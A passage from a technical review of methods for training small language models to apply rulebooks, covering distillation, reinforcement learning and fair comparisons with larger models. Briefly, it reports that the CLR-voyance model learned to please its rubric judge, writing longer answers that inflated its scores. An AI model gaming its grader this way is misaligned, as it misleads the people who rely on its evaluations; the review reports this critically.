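| Forward KL from the teacher | | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | | 0.58 | 0.68 |

By forward KL, B is much the better student, even though it takes the invalid step one time in three. Nearly all of A's forward KL comes from rarely starting with the tuition exception, which does no harm if A applies it next. By reverse KL, A is better. Over ten such steps, A would avoid every invalid step 82% of the time, and B less than 2%. Applying a rule takes only one valid line of reasoning, so reverse KL usually suits this task better.

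The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the student can't copy the teacher exactly, since an exact copy has a KL of zero in both directions. Small models usually can't copy the teacher exactly.

Reverse KL also has a weakness, because it penalizes a student only lightly for dropping a rare but useful behavior. Suppose the teacher goes straight to the basic rule 90% of the time and checks for an unusual exception 10% of the time. A student that checks only once in a thousand times has a forward KL of 0.37 but a reverse KL of just 0.10. A trainer who uses reverse KL should therefore include plenty of cases in which the exception changes the answer, because the teacher will give the check a high probability in those cases.

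### Distilling a prompt that contains the rules

Putting a rulebook in a model's prompt changes what the model writes, and a trainer can use that change as a training signal. The teacher sees the rules and the case. The student sees only the case, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1/n) Σ KL( T(· | rules, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

If the training works, the student behaves as if it had been given the rules. The trainer doesn't need correct answers, as long as the teacher can follow the rules it is given.

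Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of what they called rule distillation in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*. They used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and three invented rules. The first defined a new arithmetic operation that adds two numbers and then adds 1. The second required the model to refuse harmful requests, even those framed as role play, while still answering harmless ones. The third required it to speak positively about the political actions of a fictional President Bob, except for his environmental policies, which it had to speak about negatively.

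The table shows how often responses about Bob had the right tone, averaged over environmental and other questions.

| Model | 8 training examples | 32 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, rule in the prompt | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Trained on examples without the rule | 54.4% | 72.7% |
| Trained on examples with the rule, then tested without it | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Rule distillation, tested without the rule | 63.2% | 79.2% |
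| The teacher, rule in the prompt | 84.3% | 95.1% |

The model trained with the rule in its prompt did no better than an untrained one once the rule was removed, and it praised Bob's environmental policies every time. It had learned to use the rule from the prompt but had not memorized it. A student fine-tuned on prompts that contain the rulebook should fail in the same way if the rulebook is later dropped to save money. Rule distillation did store the rule, and it beat training on plain examples by 6 to 9 points, but the student with 32 examples was still 16 points behind its teacher on a rule with a single exception.

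Matching the output probabilities was not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues added a term that brings the student's internal activations close to the teacher's, layer by layer and word by word:

L = L(output probabilities) + α · L(internal activations)

On the arithmetic task with 32 examples, the student got 97.4% right with this extra term and 28.2% without it. Since the term pairs each layer of the student with the same layer of the teacher, it suits two copies of one model better than a large teacher and a small student.

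The method typically fails when the teacher misinterprets the rule. A 7-billion-parameter version did badly on the arithmetic task with the rule in its prompt, and so did the student trained from it. Yang and colleagues corrected the teacher's wrong answers by hand and briefly fine-tuned it on the corrections. This procedure also produced the results in the table. They taught one rule at a time, so their experiments don't show whether the method works for a rulebook whose provisions interact.

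### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation reverses the roles in imitation. The student writes the trace and the teacher scores it, word by word, with the reverse KL:

L = average over the student's own text of [ log S(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log T(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

A word gets a high loss when the student assigns it a high probability and the teacher assigns it a low one. "On-policy" means that the student generates the training text, so it trains on the situations it will encounter in use, including those that follow its own mistakes.

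Thinking Machines Lab shows how a teacher's loss locates a student's error. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the answer is zero because the ice melts. A 235-billion-parameter teacher assigned the highest loss to the words that began each mistake. The wrong final answer got almost no loss because it followed predictably from the preceding text. In a reasoning trace about tax, the loss would similarly fall on the sentence that misreads the exception, not on the conclusion.

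Training requires cases but not answers or traces, and it can save a lot of computation. The figures below are the Qwen team's own, for one student model that started from the same imitation-trained version in each run.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not published |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
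| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

At the rental price of $1 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $1,800 compared with $18,000. Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version, using on-policy distillation to raise the model from the 60% it had reached by imitation to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated the computing cost at a ninth of what imitation would need to reach the same score if the traces already existed, and a thirtieth if a teacher had to write them first.

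These ratios are rough. The cost of reaching 70% by imitation is extrapolated, and the exam has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is three problems. Thinking Machines Lab also sells a training service that supports the method. More importantly for small models, the lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher in its run because it did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model used to calculate costs. The run therefore shows cheap transfer between models of equal size, not compression of a large model into a small one.

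On-policy distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because it scores every word instead of only the whole attempt. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the starting model, which matched it in under 10 steps. But the teacher needed those 70 steps first, so distillation saves compute only for a trainer who already has a good teacher.

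The method can also reuse cases. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student came close to its teacher on the whole examination. That might encourage a hospital or tax office with few cases, but the student probably learned a general way of working through problems, and a single tax case can't teach a provision that the case doesn't involve.

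One typical failure of on-policy distillation is that a student can't get credit for something it never writes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student with no knowledge of a field may start with a near-zero probability of producing the relevant words. Its remedy is to begin with imitation, which can introduce new material, and then use on-policy distillation. For a rulebook, that means teaching the $10,000 limit by imitation before expecting the student to apply it.

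The teacher's scores can also become unreliable. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes this problem in multi-turn tasks, where the student's own actions lead it into situations that the teacher can't judge well. If a student invents a tax provision and reasons from it for a page, the teacher has to predict the next word of a text based on a falsehood. A method called ReOPD avoids the worst of this by having the student take each action from a point in a recorded teacher session.

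The trainer needs the probabilities that the teacher would give to text the student wrote. An open model on the trainer's own machines can provide these, but most closed models do not. The two models should also split text into the same word pieces. Fu and colleagues used an OpenAI teacher and a Google student that split text differently, so they had to write a program to align the pieces. Where the pieces did not line up one to one, they used the teacher's text instead.

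### On-policy distillation with the rules in the prompt

A trainer can combine the last two methods by having the student write without the rules while a teacher that has them scores what it writes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) tested this with two long prompts, one for answering medical exam questions and one for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. The teacher was a copy of the student that had the prompt and was not updated during training. The table gives accuracy on 500 test cases for each task.

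| Model and task | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Forward KL, teacher's text | Reverse KL, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
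| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |

The on-policy version won five of the six comparisons and nearly tied the sixth. With 500 test cases, a gap of one or two points could be chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't. Oddly, every student beat its own teacher, which was the same model with the prompt. Selection may explain part of this. At least in their maths and game experiments, Ye and colleagues saved the student every two steps and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the result.

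The teacher should stay fixed during training. When Ye and colleagues let it change along with a 3-billion-parameter student, accuracy on the medical task was 50.0% instead of 56.8%. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to learn from copies of themselves that were given privileged information, such as the solution to a maths problem. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models, this harmed performance on long reasoning traces.

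Ye and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter model on long maths traces, from 75.0% to 79.7%, using a frozen teacher with a list of general tips. The difference may be due to the type of information the teacher has. A teacher that has the solution may give high probability to shortcuts that a student without it can't safely take, whereas a rulebook is closer to a list of tips. Until someone tests this on a rulebook, it makes sense to measure accuracy on the longest cases separately.

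### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no teacher, because the student learns from its own attempts. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the student make several attempts at each case and compares each attempt's reward r with those of the others:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

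If two of eight attempts are right, each of these gets an A of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then maximises the average, over all attempts and word pieces, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the word piece's probability now divided by its probability when the student wrote the attempt. The clip function holds ρ within a small distance ε of 1, so that one lucky attempt can't change the student too much at once.

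The trainer needs cases of the right difficulty, with answers that a program can check. If all eight attempts at a case are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the student learns nothing from it. A student that solves a case one time in four will get a mix of right and wrong answers in 90% of groups, but a student that solves it one time in a hundred will get a mix in only 8%. Cases that involve a rulebook's exceptions are often ones the student almost never solves.

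In the other typical failure, which also weakens rejection sampling, a misreading that happens to reach the right answer gets the full reward, and training reinforces it. The small model that used Prolog only to print its answers showed a more elaborate version of the same problem.

#### RuleReasoner

Liu, Li and Zheng (2025), in *RuleReasoner*, applied this method to rule-based reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 28,600 questions from eight logic data sets. Each question comes with its own rules, so the student learns to apply them without having to memorise a rulebook. The reward is 1 for an answer that matches the reference answer and −1 for any other.

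Their addition to plain GRPO is a way of choosing which data set to practise on. They keep a running average of the reward in each data set, measure how far it falls short of 1, and sample in proportion to

exp((shortfall + 0.1) / 0.5)

A data set with an average reward of 0.4 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.9. The table shows average accuracy on test questions from the eight training data sets and on three out-of-distribution tests.

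| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 27.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitating traces | 81.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| RuleReasoner, 4 billion | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| RuleReasoner, 8 billion | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 79.9% | about 71% |

Training by imitation nearly matched RuleReasoner on familiar kinds of question but fell 15 points behind on unfamiliar ones. One example asks whether Dave, who is cold, is furry, given the rules that cold things are green, green things are smart and smart things are furry. The untrained model treated the facts that furry things are white and Dave is blue as a contradiction and answered "unknown". The trained model applied the three rules in turn and answered correctly.

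The 8-billion-parameter model beat o1 by 10.4 points on the out-of-distribution tests. The paper's introduction gives 14, but that doesn't fit its other figures. OpenAI has long since replaced o1, and some of the scores for large models look too low. DeepSeek-R1 got 27% on a data set where most of the other large models scored around 90%, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the 2,048-token limit on answers. One of the three tests may also be closer to the training data than its label implies, because it includes puzzles about the order of birds on a branch, and one of the training sets also consists of ordering puzzles. RuleReasoner's largest gain, 71.4 points, came on that test.

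RuleReasoner scored only 46.8% on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, against 98.0% for o1. The student that imitated long traces scored 68.6%, probably because a teacher's traces can show solutions that the student would rarely find by itself. Real rulebooks also contain noisy or redundant rules, which Liu, Li and Zheng say easily distract their model, and long chains of rules, on which they say they have not tested it.

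#### AlphaMed

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the AlphaMed medical models without any teacher's traces. They started from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had them attempt each of 19,178 multiple-choice exam questions eight times, and gave a reward of 1 for choosing the right option and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 300 steps, a single pass through the questions. The models began to write numbered steps before answering, although the reward depended only on the option they chose.

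The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with two models trained on larger models' traces and with an untrained model almost nine times its size. Only MedQA resembles the training questions.

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | GPQA, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% | 13.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, OpenAI traces | 72.6% | 79.2% | 55.4% | 16.8% |
| m1 7B, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 75.8% | 75.8% | 53.1% | 19.8% |
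| AlphaMed 8B, no traces | 76.2% | 80.4% | 58.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 78.5% | 55.7% | 21.3% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 is the fairest comparison for AlphaMed because both started from the same Llama model. AlphaMed beat it on every test, but by modest margins, and both models get fewer than a quarter of the hardest questions right. Still, someone with a good set of questions and answers may not need a teacher's traces to train a model.

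The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. In a pilot, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained separate student models on 1,200 questions from each of three sources. Doubling the number of questions from the US medical licensing exam raised average accuracy from 58.96% to 59.88%, while doubling the number from PubMedQA barely changed it (55.71% to 55.58%). PubMedQA's training answers are noisy because they come from an automatic procedure that looks for negations in research abstracts. An organisation's past decisions could be similarly noisy if the staff who made them disagreed about the rules.

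Student models trained only on the easiest questions also matched HuatuoGPT-o1 on several of the tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that multiple-choice tests may not measure medical reasoning well, which also weakens the evidence for their own model.

AlphaMed's questions contain no rules, so the student had to use medical knowledge it already had. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning shapes behaviour but teaches new knowledge poorly. If so, AlphaMed's method wouldn't work for a private rulebook the student has never seen. The trainer would have to put the relevant rules in each prompt, as RuleReasoner's data does, or teach them by imitation before using reinforcement learning, as MedGuideX does with clinical guidelines.

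### Losing the reasoning trace

Many organisations have records of decisions without the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on such records can stop it from reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that write a reasoning trace in a marked section before answering. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions whose answers had an explanation but no such section, and counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and separable from the answer.

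Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, ended up producing no valid traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have seemed to be going well. The models may still have included explanations in their answers, as in the training examples, but the study did not measure that.

The damage spread to other subjects. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of grade-school maths problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a valid trace, which implies only about 53% when it did not, although the problems where it failed to write one may also have been harder.

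Training examples without reasoning can either omit the marked reasoning section or include it empty, and this choice made a large difference. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost all its valid traces on chemistry when the section was omitted, but kept 71% when it was included empty. Qwen3-8B, however, did better on the maths problems with the section omitted. The models' default formats were not reliably the better choice.

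Twist and colleagues tested a simple remedy called loss masking. The trainer includes the empty section but leaves it out of the loss, so the student is not trained to reproduce it. This preserved many more valid traces in three of the four models. For Qwen3-8B, the best chemistry accuracy with masking was 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when GPT-5 mini wrote traces for the training data. But training on a teacher's traces left OLMo-3-7B with valid traces on only 22% of the maths problems, mostly because it began traces and did not finish them.

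A valid trace in this sense can still contain bad reasoning, but the measure is easy to compute, and a trainer can track it alongside accuracy during training.

### Losing general ability

Specialising a small model can also make it lose abilities unrelated to the task. In 2023, Fu and colleagues found that accuracy on BigBench Hard fell at every model size they trained. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

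| Size | Maths (GSM8K) | BigBench Hard, step by step | BigBench Hard, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% → 13.4% | 25.9% → 0.1% | 24.2% → 3.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.9% → 0.3% | 30.3% → 6.5% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 35.8% → 0.0% | 39.9% → 3.2% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% → 27.1% | 41.8% → 0.0% | 47.4% → 19.6% |

The models lost the ability to reason step by step about other tasks as soon as training began, while their direct answers got worse gradually. Only the largest model kept a substantial part of its general ability. Fu and colleagues saw this as a trade-off in which training moves all of a small model's limited capacity to one task.

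Newer models lose less of their existing ability during training, but they still lose some. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85% to 45%. When the training data included 30% ordinary chat data, the IF-eval score fell only to 79%, but the document score reached only 36%. With LoRA, the model learned less and still forgot.

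On-policy distillation repaired most of the damage. Thinking Machines Lab used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts, and the student's IF-eval score recovered to 83% while its document score rose to 41%. Ye and colleagues also found less forgetting with on-policy training. After on-policy training on the safety prompt, a 3-billion-parameter student scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than one trained on the teacher's text, and almost as high as it had before training.

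If a student will only apply one rulebook, forgetting how to do other things might not matter until the rules change. If Congress raised the home limit to $20,000, the quickest fix would be to put the new limit in the student's prompt, but that works only if the student still follows instructions. A trainer can test this before release by putting an invented amendment in the prompt and checking whether the answers change.

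## Comparing the small model with larger ones

The owner of a trained student model needs to know whether it does the job as well as the larger model it would replace. Published comparisons show this less often than they seem to, because the test setup can determine which model does better.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, both models need the same access to the rules. The small model has trained on thousands of cases before testing, so the larger model's prompt should at least include the full rulebook, with its exceptions, and a few worked examples showing the expected form of answer. The organ-failure study left the exceptions out of the larger models' prompt.

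The larger model should be a current one, run at full reasoning effort with a token limit high enough for it to finish its answers. The limit in the RuleReasoner tests may have been too low. An organisation that would only pay for a cheaper setting can test that too, but it should report both results.

Researchers should test the student on new cases and state how these differ from the training cases. New patients from the same hospital are an easier test than a guideline the student has never seen, and an amended rule is probably harder still.

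Both models should answer the same cases, so that a paired statistical test can compare them case by case. Each model should also answer every case several times, since most models choose their words partly at random. Training also involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so ideally researchers would train the student two or three times and report the spread of results.

### How large a difference has to be

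MedQA, the medical exam test in both the AlphaMed and MedGuideX studies, has 1,273 questions. Suppose two models each score about 80% on it. If their scores are treated as independent, the smallest difference that luck would produce less than one time in twenty is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,273) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points, which is 40 questions. A model that scores 82% may therefore be no better than one that scores 80%.

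A paired test uses more of the information. McNemar's test ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only the first model got right, and c the number that only the second got right, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely to be luck. Models with unrelated errors would disagree on about 407 of the 1,273 questions, and the paired test would need the same lead of 40. Real models tend to stumble on the same hard questions. If they disagree on only 190, a lead of 27 is enough, or 2.1 points.

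AlphaMed beat m1, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, by 0.4 points on MedQA, or five questions, so the two are effectively tied. Training corrected 133 of the 9-billion-parameter MedGuideX student's case-report answers and made 55 correct ones wrong, a statistically significant improvement (z = 5.7).

On a small test set, the gap between scores must be much larger to be statistically significant. With 200 questions and scores near 50%, two independent scores must differ by almost 10 points. Statistical tests can't correct for a biased grader or an unfair prompt, which matter more than chance in the comparisons below.

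### Legal documents

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) compares nine models on three legal tests without training any of them. In ContractNLI, the model decides whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. In CaseHOLD, it reads an excerpt from a court opinion and chooses which of five legal holdings belongs there. In the third test, it reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and identifies which of 11 articles the state violated.

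Vaddi's statistics are unusually careful for this field. The study gave every model the same cases, drew three random samples from each test, tried five prompt styles and used paired significance tests, including McNemar's. It took 405 runs and cost $62.

| Model | Parameters | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD | Human rights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 62.2% | 2.9% | 47.2% |
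| Qwen3-A3B | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 77.5% | 55.8% | 6.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 68.3% | 54.4% | 5.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 57.8% | 57.8% | 3.9% | 39.8% |
| Nemotron-9B | 9 billion | 30.5% | 20.4% | 2.3% | 17.7% |

Vaddi concludes that a model with 3 billion active parameters matches GPT-4o-mini, since the 0.7-point gap in their average scores is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). But Qwen3-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. This makes it fast, but a machine still has to store all 30 billion, which takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. The study's best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 4.6 points below GPT-4o-mini.

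The average also hides differences between the tests. All nine models failed the human-rights test, which counts an answer only if it lists exactly the right articles, and this makes their averages more similar. On CaseHOLD, Qwen3-A3B trailed by 6.4 points across all prompts, but led by 71.2% to 67.9% when the prompt included three solved examples. An organisation would use the best prompt it could find for each model, so the comparison with solved examples is more useful.

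The reported margins of error, about one point either way on ContractNLI, are too narrow. They were calculated as if each model's 7,500 answers were independent, but those answers come from at most 1,500 questions, each asked in five ways. A margin of about two points is more realistic, and the CaseHOLD gap is still much larger than chance would explain.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average CaseHOLD score by 16 points. Vaddi suggests that most models lose track of the answer format when they reason at length. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the program can take the first option it finds when a response names several. If a model works through options A to E before choosing D, the program could record its answer as A. The prompt also limited reasoning to 512 tokens.

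The two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and were the cheaper versions even then, so the study compares small models that weren't fine-tuned with old, inexpensive commercial ones. Vaddi also quotes published scores for fine-tuned small models that beat every prompted model in the study. Legal-BERT scored 75.3% on CaseHOLD, where the best prompted model scored 71.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter SaulLM scored 83.4% on ContractNLI, where the best prompted model scored 79.9%. The fine-tuned scores come from other papers and possibly other test cases, so they can't be compared case by case with the study's results.

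### Health advice

*Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, comes closer to giving every model equal access to the rules. It uses the National Health Service's public web pages, which describe almost 1,000 conditions and what to do about each. For every question, a search program picked five summarised pages and gave the same five to every model. Each model had to name the condition and choose between self-care, urgent primary care and the emergency department.

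GPT-4o wrote 1,000 test questions in the voice of invented patients. One patient is a 65-year-old woman who had a hip replacement two weeks ago. The area is now red and swollen, and her temperature is 38.5°C, so the right advice is urgent primary care. Some patients exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down.

Chan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on 2,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They removed any training question that had the same condition and advice as a test question. The table gives averages over ten runs.

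| Model, with five pages | Memory | Right condition | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 53% | 47% |
| Trained, 3 billion | 6 GB | 56% | 48% |
| Trained, 32 billion | 64 GB | 56% | 51% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64 GB | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 56% | 54% |
| o3-mini | Undisclosed | 57% | 56% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student came within a point of the untrained 32-billion-parameter model on conditions and within three on advice, using a twentieth of the memory. It also came close to its teacher. Chan and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of each size and found that the smallest models gained most, because without training they had trouble interpreting the pages.

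However, the test makes it hard for a better model to show its advantage. The search program found the right page for only 76% of the questions, and Chan and colleagues treat that as the highest possible score on conditions. The pages also made little difference to the advice: with them, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 56% to 54% and o3-mini's from 54% to 56%. Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, so no model did well on advice, the part of the test most like applying a rule. The 1.5-billion-parameter student was nine points behind o3-mini on advice, about twice the gap that chance could explain with 1,000 questions.

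Scores varied by only about one point across ten runs, but this reflects just the randomness in each model's answers. The particular set of test questions GPT-4o wrote adds about 1.6 points of uncertainty to each score. GPT-4o also wrote the training questions, so the student had practised on the style of the test. A clinician reviewed only a subset of the questions.

Given the same pages, s1.1-32B, a reasoning model trained on about 1,000 general traces, did worse than the model of the same size with no reasoning training. It got 49% of conditions and 46% of the advice right. On straightforward questions, it also underestimated urgency over 40% more often than the 32-billion-parameter student trained on health cases.

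### Hospital care

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) report in *CLR-voyance* that an 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 at hospital decisions. They cut each patient's MIMIC-IV record at a random point and showed the model only what came before. Another language model, with access to the whole record, wrote a question, such as whether to change an antibiotic dose because of the patient's kidney function. It also wrote a reference answer and a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria based on what the doctors went on to do.

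Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe advice. A judge model checks the answer against the list, and

score = (points of all the criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

with results below 0 raised to 0. Nagar and colleagues used this score as the reward in GRPO, then combined the trained parameters with the original ones, a technique called model merging that can restore general abilities.

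| Model | Score on about 7,900 test cases |
|---|---|
| CLR-voyance-8B | 84.91% |
| The same model before merging | 77.95% |
| GPT-5 | 77.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 75.28% |
| MedGemma-27B | 66.66% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 51.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.99% |

The student's lead over GPT-5 is statistically significant (paired test, p < 10⁻³⁰⁰). But the same rubric method both trained the student and graded the test, so the student had learned what the judge rewards and GPT-5 had not. One visible effect is that the student's answers were longer, averaging about 8,300 characters compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5. The student's largest lead, 21 points, was on completeness.

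The judge, Qwen3-32B, also belongs to the same model family as the student, which may have biased its grades. Nagar and colleagues found strong bias in another judge, GPT-5, which chose its own answers over CLR-voyance's every time. Four physicians also graded answers against the rubrics, and Qwen3-32B agreed with them on 77% of the criteria.

The physicians give a more independent comparison, and whether they preferred the small model depended on who was judging. In blind tests, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 in 85.6% of pairs, while two family doctors preferred it in 48.0% (margin of error 41% to 55%). The surgeons liked exhaustive answers because missing something could be negligent. The family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests.

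CLR-voyance-8B had mixed results on outside tests of 200 questions each. It scored slightly above GPT-5 on DDXPlus, a test of diagnosis, but the difference was too small to confirm with 200 questions. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires working out clinical formulas and is the closest of these tests to applying a rulebook, it scored 46.0%, while GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 67.5%.

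The test also leaves out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the doctors' decisions can serve as a guide to good care. The student's performance on these patients is therefore unknown. Even so, a public hospital has used CLR-voyance for more than six months to draft parts of its notes, which clinicians can edit before saving. The hospital runs the model on its own machines, and the largest model they can run fast enough for its needs has 8 billion parameters.

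DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored only 11.99%, even though DeepSeek had trained it on traces from one of the best reasoning models of early 2025. Nagar and colleagues found that it wrote long traces that met none of the positive criteria for accuracy or completeness. They suggest that general reasoning training, which relies heavily on maths and code, does not carry over to hospital records. The length of the records may also explain some of the failure. They run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a related DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters produced cut-off, repetitive or empty text for most cases. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a small model by its maths scores.

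### How small a model can be

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Study into Small Reasoning Language Models*, tried the main training methods on a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. They trained it on about 7,000 GSM8K problems and tested it on new problems from the same set and on the harder MATH500.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 45.5% | 31.4% |
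| After imitating GSM8K solutions | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| After imitating a larger model's traces | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained on this task | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained on this task | 90.6% | 75.2% |

Both kinds of imitation made the model worse, while reinforcement learning added 8.5 points on GSM8K. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone, and training collapsed in two of the configurations. Switching to a newer model of almost the same size added 28 points, over three times as much as the best training method. The trained model still scored 37 points below the 7-billion-parameter model on the easier test.

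The results cover only one old base model and no rulebooks, so they don't rule out a half-billion-parameter student for a narrow task. Slightly larger students did well on contract questions in LegalDrill. But if a case takes several steps of reasoning, it makes sense to try a newer or larger base model before spending time on training methods.

### The comparisons side by side

The table sets these studies beside three that earlier sections covered. The last column gives the small model's score first.

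| Work | Small model | Larger model, year of release | Who had the rules | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staniek and colleagues | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | Larger model in its prompt, student from training | New patients, same database | 97.9% v 23.6% (first-day SOFA total) |
| MedGuideX | 9 billion | GPT-5.0, 2025 | Neither in the prompt, student trained on guidelines | Exam questions from another source | 80.1% v 87.4% |
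| RuleReasoner | 8 billion | o1, 2024 | Both, in each question | Unfamiliar logic puzzles | 81.7% v about 71% |
| Vaddi | 30 billion, 3 billion active, untrained | GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Neither | Standard legal tests | 46.5% v 47.2% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Untrained Qwen2.5-32B, 2024 | Both, the same five pages | New questions, same generator | 53% v 54% (condition) |
| Nagar and colleagues | 8 billion | GPT-5, 2025 | Neither, student trained on the rubrics | New admissions, same database and grading method | 84.9% v 77.8% |
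| Zhuang and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | No rulebook | New problems, same source | 54.0% v 90.6% |

The small model clearly beats the larger one in three rows, but each of those comparisons has a flaw that favours the small model. Staniek and colleagues gave the larger model one worked example and the small model 15,000, RuleReasoner's token limit may have cut o1's output short, and CLR-voyance was trained with the same method used to grade it. MedGuideX has the cleanest comparison with a leading company's model, and its small model scored 7 points lower.

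None of the leading companies' models in the table is newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, so the table can't show how far a small model is from the best available today. This is partly because models now improve faster than papers appear.

### Whether small specialists are enough

Nvidia researchers make the general case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), which focuses on agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools. They argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do, because it repeats the same few kinds of request, such as reading a form or filling in a database query, and a small model can learn each one.

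The researchers favour small models for their reliability as well as their price. Software that reads a model's output needs one exact format, and a model trained on only that format should be less likely to use another. Serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. An organisation can also log its agent's requests and use them as training data; 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. The researchers would use small models by default and call a large one when a request needs general reasoning.

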